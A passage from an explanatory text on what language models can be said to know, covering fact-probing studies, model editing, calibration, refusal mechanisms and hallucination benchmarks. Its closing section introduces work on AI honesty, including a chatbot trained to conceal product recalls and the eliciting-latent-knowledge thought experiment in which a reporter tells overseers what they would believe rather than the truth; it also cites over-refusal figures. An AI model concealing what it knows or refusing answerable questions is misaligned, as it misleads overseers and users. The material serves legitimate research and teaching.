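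Some disagreements would remain even if nobody used the word "understand". One is about how much a system can work out about the world from text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the syntax of English but a very different interpretation. They say a model trained on that community's writings would end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English. This assumes that people could talk about entirely different things and still produce the same patterns of words. Piantadosi and Hill's approach suggests instead that the relations among words reflect what the words are about and partly determine it. How much they do so is partly an empirical question. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites Ellie Pavlick's view that studying models' internal representations should settle it, which thought experiments alone cannot do. A later section covers one such attempt,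 the work on internal models of game boards. Another factual question is whether a model trained only to predict text would keep failing at new practical problems, as Bender and Koller expected.

Bender and Koller wanted the answer to guide research. They doubted that steady progress on benchmarks was leading towards systems that understand language as people do. A laboratory choosing between more text and data that connect words with images or actions needs to know what text alone can teach. It can find out by comparing the resulting systems, without deciding what "meaning" means. Mitchell and Krakauer consider larger decisions, such as whether to trust machines to drive cars or diagnose diseases. For those decisions, the useful evidence is again how the systems behave, in cases unlike those in the tests.

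Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion would change very little in practice. They advise a reader who has asked a chatbot about flying mammals to take "bat" as the animal, because that reading is the most likely to teach her something, but she would have done so anyway. They also raise the question of whether she is justified in believing the answer, which could matter to her, but they leave it open. If a chatbot asserts nothing, its output is not testimony, and a reader who believes it because she thinks she is being told something may have less justification than she supposes.

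## "The model knows that Paris is the capital of France"

Researchers who wanted to count the facts a language model had learned in training needed a rule for when to say it "knows" a fact. "Paris is the capital of France" is a good sentence for comparing their rules, because nobody disputes that it is true or that today's chatbots will produce it on request.

### Filling in the blank

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) represented each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, *has as its capital*, Paris. For each relation they wrote a sentence with a gap where the object belongs, and said that a model knows the fact if it fills the gap correctly. By this rule, a model that completes "The capital of France is ___" with "Paris" knows that Paris is the capital of France. Companies and researchers keep such facts in databases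 called knowledge bases, which take a lot of work to build, and Petroni and colleagues wanted to find out whether a language model trained on ordinary text could do the same job.

The best model tested was a large version of BERT, the Google model from the previous section. BERT learns by filling gaps in text, so the test suited it. For each gap, it had to rank about 21,000 words, and its answer counted only if the right word came first. On one-to-one relations, such as "capital of", it was right 74.5% of the time. Across all 41 relations, which covered about 34,000 facts, it scored 32.3%. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for the relation scored 22.0%.

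Petroni and colleagues called such figures a lower bound on what a model knows, since a differently worded sentence might have produced the right answer. Similarly, a database that contains a fact returns nothing if someone asks for "is-working-for" when the relation is named "works-for".

Correct answers can mislead too. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might only have learned which subjects and objects tend to occur together. When they gave it "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", its top five answers were all Italian cities, with Rome and Florence (the right answer) almost level. Someone who had never heard of Conti could guess about as well from his name. *K-Adapter* (2020) describes how other researchers later removed the questions that are easy to answer from the name alone. In *CoLAKE* (2020), a smaller BERT's score fell from 32.5% to 23.3% on the filtered set.

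The name "France" doesn't give away "Paris" in the same way, but a system that had only learned to put "Paris" after "France" would still pass the test for the capital. Detecting this would take other questions, such as one about France's largest port.

### Asking again in other words

One way to check is to reword the question. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, so that they could compare a model's answers to, say, "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". They also made the task easier by letting the model choose only among answers that fit the relation, such as a list of cities for a question about a birthplace. The large BERT gave the same answer to 61.1% of the pairs of wordings. How many facts it "knew" depended on how many wordings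 it had to get right:

| Rule for crediting the model with a fact | Share of facts, averaged over relations |
|---|---|
| Right in at least one wording | 65.7% |
| Right in the standard wording | 48.1% |
| Right in every wording | 29.5% |

The lower-bound argument supports using the top row, but that row can overcount what a model knows. Each relation has between eight and nine wordings on average and a short list of possible answers, so the model gets several chances to guess correctly. The bottom row can undercount, because one clumsy paraphrase is enough to exclude a fact. Such paraphrases were probably rare, since graduate students who checked a sample agreed in 95.5% of cases that the paraphrases were equivalent.

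Consistency alone isn't knowledge either. The baseline that always gives the commonest answer is perfectly consistent, and right 23.1% of the time.

I think the case for demanding consistency rests on the idea that someone who knows *that* Paris is the capital of France knows a proposition, which many different sentences can express. A system that answers "Paris" to one wording and "Lyon" to another looks more like LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, with a separate entry for each wording. BERT wasn't quite like that. Its answers agreed across wordings more often for facts it got right at least once (65.2%) than for facts it never got right (48.1%), so getting a fact right was associated with some independence from the wording.

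Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, found much more inconsistency in other languages than in English. These percentages describe small models from before the chatbot era, however, and don't show how consistent current models are. Elazar and colleagues already reduced BERT's inconsistency by penalising it in training for giving different answers to paraphrases, and the improvement carried over to relations it had not trained on. Inconsistency therefore depends at least partly on how developers train a model.

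### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Correct answers, even consistent ones, don't show what in the network produces them. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a model stores a fact and then change it there.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains the procedure. They gave the model a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and disturbed its internal activity until it no longer answered "Paris". Then they restored the original activity piece by piece and noted which pieces brought the answer back. The important ones turned out to be in the middle layers, in components called multilayer perceptrons. Meng and colleagues suggested that such a component works by keys and values. The numbers that stand for "Eiffel Tower" are a key, k, and the component's weights, W, turn it into a value, v,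 which carries properties of the tower such as its location:

W k = v

To move the tower, they calculated a new value, v*, that leads the model to answer "Rome". They then added a correction, Δ, to the weights, so that the old key produces the new value:

(W + Δ) k = v*

The correction is a rank-one matrix, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. This gives the method its name, rank-one model editing, or ROME.

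Meng and colleagues made each edit with a single sentence, then checked whether paraphrases also gave the new answer and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. Both scores were high, though not perfect. If the model had stored each wording separately, an edit made with one sentence would not have changed its answers to paraphrases. The edits sometimes affected more than paraphrases. After an edit that put the tower in Berlin, the model wrote that a person walking to it passes the Brandenburg Gate.

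But the edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues report that the model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. If the same holds for capitals, an editor who changes the answer to "The capital of France is ___" still has to change the answer to "Paris is the capital of ___". People also recall some facts more easily in one direction than the other, but someone convinced that France had moved its capital to Lyon would not need to hear separately that Lyon was now the capital of France. On this evidence, the model has something narrower than a proposition, though wider than a sentence.

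The claim about location has held up less well. Budding reports that when Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, edits at other places in the network succeeded about as often as edits at the place the tracing had picked out. Information about the tower passes through many layers on its way to the output, and a change at any of several points could redirect it. A successful edit therefore shows that a component can affect the answer, but not that the fact was stored only there. Budding suggests that the model may also spread a fact over several layers. An engineer can't rely on the tracing to find the right place to correct an error.

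*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes tests, built by two other groups, of whether a model also updates the facts that follow from an edited one. If an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi to another team, for example, the model should also change the league he plays in and the country where he lives. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) applies a similar idea to longer passages. In its guide for raters, a passage in which the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome and symbolises Italian culture and engineering gets top marks for consistency.

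However, it isn't obvious what *should* follow from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome." The sentence doesn't settle whether somebody moved the tower or it was always there, and if somebody moved it, a French engineer may still have built it. A person who heard the news would ask which was true, but the edited model has no record of what happened. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model will produce plausible new claims without any evidence for them.

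*Circuit-Diff* (2026) lists the features that appeared and disappeared inside the network when the edit moved the tower from Paris to Rome. The new features included some for Roman history, mythology and the Church (one responds strongly to a text about rival popes in Rome and Avignon), while some features for French history disappeared. So the edit changed a range of related associations as well as the city's name, which helps to explain details like the Brandenburg Gate. It doesn't establish that the model works out consequences, because a system that only associated words would also bring up popes when somebody mentioned Rome.

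### Five definitions from epistemology

By 2024, researchers had used "knowledge" to mean right answers, consistent answers, or whatever changes when a model is edited. Fierro and colleagues thought this somewhat haphazard, so they took five definitions from philosophy. They gave each a short label and restated it so that it could apply to a language model. In the table, p stands for any statement.

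| Label | What a model needs in order to know that p | What a researcher would check for Paris |
|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge (true belief) | p is true, and the model believes p, everything that follows from p, and nothing that implies that p is false | Whether it also denies that Lyon is the capital, and so on for every other consequence |
| j-knowledge (justified true belief) | p is true, the model believes p, and there is a justification | Whether it can explain the answer correctly, or whether someone can trace the answer to training text that states it |
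| g-knowledge (knowledge as basic) | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Whether some component holds known facts, or just whether the model says "Paris" |
| v-knowledge (intellectual virtue) | p is true, and the model believes p only because it aims at truth | Whether the answer comes from material that the model treats as reliable, and not from a guess |
| p-knowledge (prediction) | The model probably believes p and its relevant consequences, and these are true | Whether it gets the related facts that matter for some task right |

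"Believes" has a technical meaning here. A model believes p if it assigns p high confidence compared with the alternatives, for example if it strongly prefers "Paris" to "Lyon" and "Marseille". (Whether a model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy is a matter for the next section.)

The condition on consequences separates tb-knowledge from Petroni's rule. Fierro and colleagues take it from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who held that knowledge is just true belief, but that nobody can have a belief without having related ones. In his view, a lucky guess doesn't count as knowledge because a guess isn't a belief. According to Fierro and colleagues, most research with fill-in-the-blank tests assumes something like tb-knowledge or p-knowledge but never checks the consequences.

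As written, though, the condition is far too strong. Every statement has infinitely many consequences, and no person believes them all, so nobody would tb-know that Paris is the capital of France. Fierro and colleagues say that a tester should sample the consequences, which makes the definition usable but leaves open how many failures to allow. p-knowledge is a weaker condition because only relevant consequences count, and the model only has to believe them with high probability, with a threshold of 0.95 in the formal version.

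Of the five definitions, g-knowledge seems to me the weakest as a translation. It comes from Timothy Williamson, who argued that knowledge can't be analysed as belief plus something else, because knowledge is the more basic notion. That thesis doesn't imply that a knower contains a bank of known statements. Fierro and colleagues don't recommend the definition either, pointing out that if a model knows whatever it says, nothing distinguishes its knowledge from its beliefs.

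They test some of the other definitions on "Platypuses are mammals", using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Its answers were that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model does not tb-know that they are. It does j-know this, because when asked to explain step by step, it listed the features that platypuses share with other mammals and added that they belong to a special group that lays eggs. It also p-knows this, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is true most of the time.

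The verdict on tb-knowledge assumes that "No, mammals do not lay eggs" allows no exceptions. A biology teacher might give the same short answer and mention the platypus only if a pupil asked, and no one would conclude that she didn't know what a platypus was. The verdict on j-knowledge is also open to doubt, because an explanation that a model produces on request may be correct without describing how the model reached its answer.

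### What 105 people said

Fierro and colleagues also put the definitions to 105 respondents, about half of whom considered themselves philosophers and 36% computer scientists. Both groups liked the virtue definition, which 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists accepted. Justified true belief won over 47% and 57%. The groups parted over simple true belief: 52% of the computer scientists agreed with it, while 49% of the philosophers disagreed. The predictive definition, the one closest to how researchers actually test models, did badly, with 60% of philosophers and 36% of computer scientists against it. Knowledge as basic did worst, with 84% and 57% against. The respondents then answered two questions about language models:

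| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do they know anything now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they, in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The rest were undecided or found the question unclear. The sample was small and recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts. It included about 38 computer scientists, so the difference between 34% and 31% is one person.

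Fierro and colleagues suggest that people disagree about models because they define knowledge slightly differently. The gap between the two groups over simple true belief fits this, since that definition is the easiest for a model to meet if one ignores its demanding clause about consequences, as the survey did for brevity. But both groups had the same favourite definition and still disagreed about whether models know anything. I suspect much of the disagreement is about what the other words in the definition mean. A philosopher who thinks knowledge comes from aiming at truth may see nothing in a next-token predictor that could aim at anything, while a computer scientist may accept a mechanism that separates recall from guessing.

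The same thing happens with belief and justification. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, hold that language models have neither, and so lack knowledge in the traditional sense. They could accept every answer in the platypus example and deny only that confidence in an answer amounts to belief. Epistemologists have long disagreed over whether justification requires a knower to be able to give her reasons (internalism) or only to have a reliable source for her belief (externalism). An externalist could say that a model's answer "Paris" is very well justified because it comes from countless texts by people who knew, while an internalist will require the model itself to have the reasons. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, tries to combine the two views and considers how justification is distributed across groups of people.

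### Tacit knowledge

Budding's proposal avoids belief and justification. She borrows a notion from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 looked for something between two extremes. At one extreme is explicit knowledge, as in a program that looks up the stored statement "Paris is the capital of France". At the other is mere conformity, where a system's answers match a rule but might come from anywhere. Davies called the middle case tacit knowledge. Nobody can simply read a rule off the system, yet there is a structure inside it that corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour. He set three conditions:

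1. *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs must stand for something.
2. *Causal systematicity*: where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one common mechanism must produce them all.
3. *Syntactic structure*: the inputs that belong together must share some physical property that makes the system send them to that mechanism.

Budding thinks that models easily meet the condition on inputs and outputs, since these are words that conventionally refer to things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object, because they deny that the outputs mean anything. The central condition is causal systematicity. Suppose a system answers "Paris" to both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". If it memorised the two answers separately, it has no tacit knowledge of where the tower is, but if one mechanism produces both, it may have. The two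 kinds of system can give identical answers, but we can distinguish them by intervening, because changing the shared mechanism changes every answer about the tower, while changing one memorised pair affects only that pair.

Budding thinks the results of Meng and colleagues matter because they are what one would expect if the edits had changed a common cause.

Davies himself thought neural networks would fail the condition on syntactic structure, because the word "coffee" produces slightly different activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the coffee inputs need not all share any one property. Budding replies that the condition is stricter than necessary. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and she argues that this similarity is enough for related inputs to follow the same path.

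Similarity alone is not enough, because "Paris" and "Rome" are similar too. Both name European capitals and appear in the same kinds of sentence, yet a model that processed both along exactly the same path would put the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum in the same city. The paths must also separate where the facts differ, and the evidence for that again has to come from interventions. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits were not perfectly specific, the same parts of a network often take part in several tasks, and Hase's result means that the tracing may not reliably identify the common cause.

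Budding's account also allows tacit knowledge of something false, because none of Davies's conditions requires the rule to be true. After a successful edit, a common mechanism leads the model to answer "Rome" to many questions about the Eiffel Tower, so it has tacit knowledge that the tower is in Rome, just as it used to have tacit knowledge that it was in Paris. In ordinary English, nobody can know that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Budding accepts that philosophers dispute whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge, but sets the question aside because she wants to explain and change what models do. Her account doesn't need a truth condition for that purpose. An engineer who wants to remove a false answer needs to find its cause, which may be just like the cause of a true one.

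### One set of answers, several verdicts

Suppose a travel company tests a model and gets the results below. (I have made them up.)

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| The capital of France is ___ | Paris |
| France's capital city is called ___ | Paris |
| The French national capital bears the name ___ | Marseille |
| Paris is the capital of ___ | France |
| How many letters are there in the name of France's capital? | Six |
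| Why is Paris considered the capital? | Because the national government has its seat there |
| 100 customers' questions about hotels in the French capital | Offers hotels in Paris 97 times |

By Petroni's rule, the model knows that Paris is the capital of France, because it fills the standard gap correctly. By the strictest of Elazar's measures it doesn't, because it isn't right in every wording. It doesn't tb-know it either, because it gets the number of letters in the capital's name wrong (there are five). It does j-know it, provided that a correct explanation counts as a justification. For booking hotels, it p-knows it, because 97% is above the 95% threshold and the number of letters is irrelevant to the task. The table isn't enough to tell whether the model v-knows it or has tacit knowledge of it, because that depends on how the model arrives at "Paris" and whether it uses the same mechanism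 for the different wordings.

Two employees might argue over whether the model knows the capital of France, one using Petroni's rule and the other the strict rule about wordings. Once each has said which rule they are using, they have nothing left to argue about, so their dispute was verbal, like the one between Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode.

The two employees may also disagree about cases that aren't in the table. One may expect the next unusual wording to produce "Paris" and the other "Marseille", or they may disagree over whether an edit to the first answer would change the second. They can settle these disagreements about the model by asking the question or making the edit. They could still disagree after that if one of them thinks that no amount of consistent behaviour adds up to a belief. Stating which definition of "know" they are using would then only move the argument to the word "believe",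 though this disagreement would not change either employee's forecast of the next answer. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes over what language models can do to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, and this may be one of them.

The company's decision depends on the results in the rows that matter for its business. If it wants the model to answer customers, the model needs to do well on the hotel questions, and the company should find out what happened in the other three. If it wanted the model to replace a database, as Petroni and colleagues had in mind, the answer "Marseille" would be a serious fault, since a database that holds a fact returns it every time. If France ever moved its capital, the company would have to check that an edit to the model had also corrected the answers to the paraphrases, the reversed question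 and the hotel questions.

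## Whether a model knows what it does not know

A chatbot that gives a wrong answer does less harm if it also warns the user that the answer may be wrong. Researchers often say that a model with this ability "knows what it doesn't know". The definitions in the previous section concern whether a model knows a particular fact. To study this ability, researchers expressed "know" as a probability, then looked inside models for what makes them decline to answer.

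Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, three models that get the same six of ten quiz questions right can differ in calibration if they state different levels of confidence.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARIED | 80% on five answers, 40% on the other five | 4 of the five at 80%, 2 of the five at 40% | 0.20 |
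| FLAT | 60% on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0.24 |
| CERTAIN | 100% on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0.40 |

CERTAIN is badly overconfident. VARIED and FLAT are both perfectly calibrated, but FLAT doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Knowing what one doesn't know, as people usually mean it, therefore requires confidence that differs between right and wrong answers as well as good calibration.

The Brier score in the last column rewards both:

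B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

In this formula, n is the number of answers, pᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is right, and yᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. At 80% confidence, a right answer adds 0.04 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.64. Another common measure, AUROC, ignores calibration. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. FLAT scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin, and VARIED scores 0.71.

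### Asking for the probability

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), measured the confidence of language models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. But when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse, and the largest model chose that option too rarely. To choose "none of the above" correctly, a model has to reject every other option instead of just picking the most likely one.

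"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested whether a model could judge its own answers. The model answered a question and was then shown the question again with its answer and two options, "True" and "False". P(True) is the probability it gave to "True". Without examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. It improved when the prompt contained worked examples and, for short answers, when the prompt also included several other answers the model had produced to the same question. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were then much more likely to be right than answers in general.

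P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is assigned to a question rather than to a particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues collected 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model, through an extra output, to predict what share of its answers would be right. If 20 of the 30 were right, the target was two-thirds. By this measure, the more often a model tends to answer a question correctly, the better it knows the answer. The researchers mention an awkward case, suggested by Owain Evans. If asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, a system that picks numbers at random will be right about three-quarters of the time, and so will seem to know the answer.

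On new trivia questions, P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. It also changed with the information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

A model trained to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question, could only partly do so on new kinds of task. After training on trivia alone, it could still separate the arithmetic problems it would get right from the others (AUROC 0.93), but on a story-completion task the AUROC was only 0.61. Its Brier score there was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time, because it gave low probabilities throughout. Training on that task as well raised the AUROC to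 0.85.

A model might predict which questions it will miss just by recognizing which ones are hard, without using any information about what it in particular knows. To check for this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of the same size on different text and picked out the trivia questions that only one of them got right. One model's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the other did. For the other model, the figures were 48% and 41%. So P(IK) contained some information about the particular model, but not much.

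*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives later and better evidence that a model's confidence is more than a judgement of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-4o first answered multiple-choice questions and later had the option of declining. Its confidence in the first round was about ten times as strong a predictor of when it would decline as question difficulty or any of the other predictors.

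### Familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the internal cause of such refusals in Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the names in between. They then searched inside the network for features that were active on one group and not the other, and found some that distinguished the groups for all four kinds of name. One was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Wilson Brown" (a made-up player), "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

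These features existed in Gemma when it had only learned to predict text, before Google trained it as a chatbot, yet they affected when the chatbot declined to answer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature also interfered with recall, because the parts of the network that retrieve facts drew less on the name.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked it as a chatbot which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said that it had no definite record of a sports figure by that name. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. These features appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the chatbot something. Unfamiliar names strengthen them, while features for known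 names and known answers suppress them. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, this suppression lets the model answer "Basketball".

Both groups tested their explanations by intervening:

| Model and question | Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2: 100 questions about unknown names | Strengthen the unknown-name feature | It refuses almost every time |
| Same questions | Strengthen the known-name feature | It refuses slightly less often |
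| Same questions | Alter the weights so that they can't produce the unknown-name feature | It refuses far less often |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku: Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen the known-answer features | It names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku: Michael Jordan's sport | Weaken the known-answer features | It sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Same question | Strengthen the unknown-name features | It does not refuse |

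The result in the last row contradicted the researchers' expectations. Ferrando and colleagues added roughly twice the original activity, and Lindsey and colleagues needed strong interventions, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. The features can clearly control refusal, but other parts of the network probably contribute to it in ordinary use.

### A famous name and a missing fact

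If familiarity with a name switches off the refusal, a model should be prone to invent things when it recognises a name but lacks the fact it needs. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers weakened these features enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the paper's co-authors.

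This is a single case, and the researchers say their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked for the pattern across 12,293 questions. They blocked the route by which the name in a question influences the answer and measured how much the model's output changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than right answers did on average. For example, a model may link Barack Obama to Chicago so strongly that it gives Chicago as his birthplace, when he was born in Honolulu.

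Methods for detecting errors from a model's confidence or internal activity were worse at detecting associated hallucinations than other wrong answers. For one Llama model, their AUROC was 0.86 to 0.93 on other wrong answers but 0.48 to 0.69 on associated hallucinations, so some methods did no better than chance. After being trained to refuse, the model declined 82% of the questions that had led to other wrong answers, but only 33% of those that had led to associated hallucinations.

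Cheang and colleagues' sorting method guarantees some of this resemblance, because it picks out wrong answers that depend on the name much as right ones do. They acknowledge this, but report that the resemblance also appeared when they disturbed other parts of the network. They conclude that internal activity mainly shows whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. The problem is largest for famous subjects. In the most popular group, 52% of answers were right, 14% were associated hallucinations, which are hard to detect, and 34% were other errors. Associated hallucinations therefore made up about three in ten of the wrong answers.

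Models can also make things up when a more direct question would have got the right response. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models gave a meaning for things that don't exist in 33.4% of cases, but were wrong in only 16.2% when asked whether the thing existed. Direct questions don't always help, however. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the features that strongly affected refusals changed this answer only slightly.

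### Confidence and refusal in newer models

The best recent models can state their confidence fairly well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 new multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25%. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, so a recent model can still be poorly calibrated.

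Some questions had answers that no model could look up or work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. On these questions, the stronger models usually put their chance of being right at 25%, although they were right more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that a stated probability may partly reflect how a model follows the instruction to give one.

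Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a set of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, separately measures whether a model declines to answer when it should. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right, including refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a lowest rate of 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

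A model can get a low hallucination rate by refusing every question. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, the lowest rate was 1%, from a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A high rate doesn't prove poor calibration either. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy in the new version, 68%, and a net score of 46. Since the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, about 22% of its answers must be wrong, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 69%. But answering raises the expected net score whenever the chance of being right is above one half. FLAT, which is perfectly calibrated, should therefore answer all ten questions, which would give it a hallucination rate of 100%. VARIED should answer only the five questions on which it is 80% sure, which would give it a rate of 17%.

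Developers also choose how cautious to make a model. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of their subjects correctly, but Llama made things up in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined more often. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini declined about half of the questions. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered.

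### Familiarity without "know"

Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude 3.5 Haiku has primitive circuits that allow it to "know the extent of its own knowledge". Their finding can be stated without "know" by saying that an internal signal of familiarity controls whether the model declines to answer. "Familiarity" is still a psychological word, but it is also easy to replace. Certain features are active on names about which the model tends to give right answers, and these features suppress others that lead it to decline.

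Compared with this, "the model knows what it doesn't know" is shorter and predicts more. Someone who hears it will expect the model to decline whenever it lacks a fact, to do so in unfamiliar kinds of task, and to admit its ignorance when asked. These are good hypotheses to test, but the evidence is against all of them as general claims. The Karpathy answer is a counterexample to the first, P(IK) was often badly calibrated on new tasks, and Gemma 2 leaned towards "yes" when asked about names it had no facts about. (Whether a model's statements match what it has inside is also a question about honesty, which the next section takes up.)

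The shorter sentence also suggests that the signal tracks truth, because people can only know what is true. But a strong association between Obama and Chicago can produce much the same internal activity whether the answer is right or wrong.

It is less clear whether the signal gives the model access to its own state. It might represent only how common a name is in the training text, which is a fact about the name rather than about the model. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, in the chatbot version of an earlier Gemma model, that predicted wrong answers moderately well (AUROC 0.73). It was also active on news reports in which police had not disclosed a man's condition, so it was not specific to gaps in the model's own information. The researchers warn that recognising names need not imply any other kind of self-knowledge.

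Even without the word "know", people could disagree about whether the signal behind a model's refusals tracks the facts it can recall or its familiarity with a name. An experiment could help to settle this. Researchers could teach a model several facts about an invented person, using only a few texts, and make it lose the facts about a famous person while leaving that person's name common in its training data. If the signal followed the facts, it would be more like a report on what the model can recall, but if it followed the name, "familiarity" would be the better description. Some people might deny that a signal counts as self-knowledge even if it followed the facts perfectly, perhaps because they think a model has no self to know about, but they would predict the same refusals as people who call it self-knowledge.

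A hospital that lets a model answer patients' questions needs it to refuse when it is too likely to be wrong. If the hospital counts the harm of a wrong answer as nine times the benefit of a right one, and p is the probability that an answer is right, answering is worthwhile only when p > 9 × (1 − p), which means above 90%. The hospital can rely on this rule only if the model's confidence is calibrated on the questions its own patients ask, and good results on trivia don't establish that. It should also check answers about well-known drugs, even when the model seems sure, because a familiar name can lead the model to answer when it lacks the relevant fact.

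## When a model is said to know one thing and say another

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a kettle has no known faults, although the manufacturer has recalled it. The same answer could come from two different problems. If the chatbot had no information about the recall, the shop can fix the problem by giving it the list of recalled products. But if training on sales figures taught it not to mention recalls, the list won't help, and the shop has to change what the training rewards.

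Researchers who study honesty in language models compare what a model says with what it "knows" or "believes". The two words are nearly interchangeable for this purpose. Knowledge traditionally requires truth as well as belief, but a model that denies what it believes is just as dishonest if the belief is false.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI operates machinery that its owner doesn't understand, and the owner can see the room only through a camera. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show if the AI takes a given series of actions. The AI then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to the owner. But a video can look good either because the diamond is safe or because somebody has tampered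 with the camera.

Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor intuitively "knows" about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted the camera's output after the camera stopped showing the room. They want to train the system to report such facts. The obvious method is to add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in the hard ones.

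At least two kinds of reporter would answer every easy case correctly. A direct translator turns the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. The two agree whenever the person is right, so they agree throughout training. If a thief then steals the diamond and tampers with the camera in a way that no person could detect, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there. If people carelessly mislabel some training cases, the simulator gets a better training score than the translator, because it copies their mistakes.

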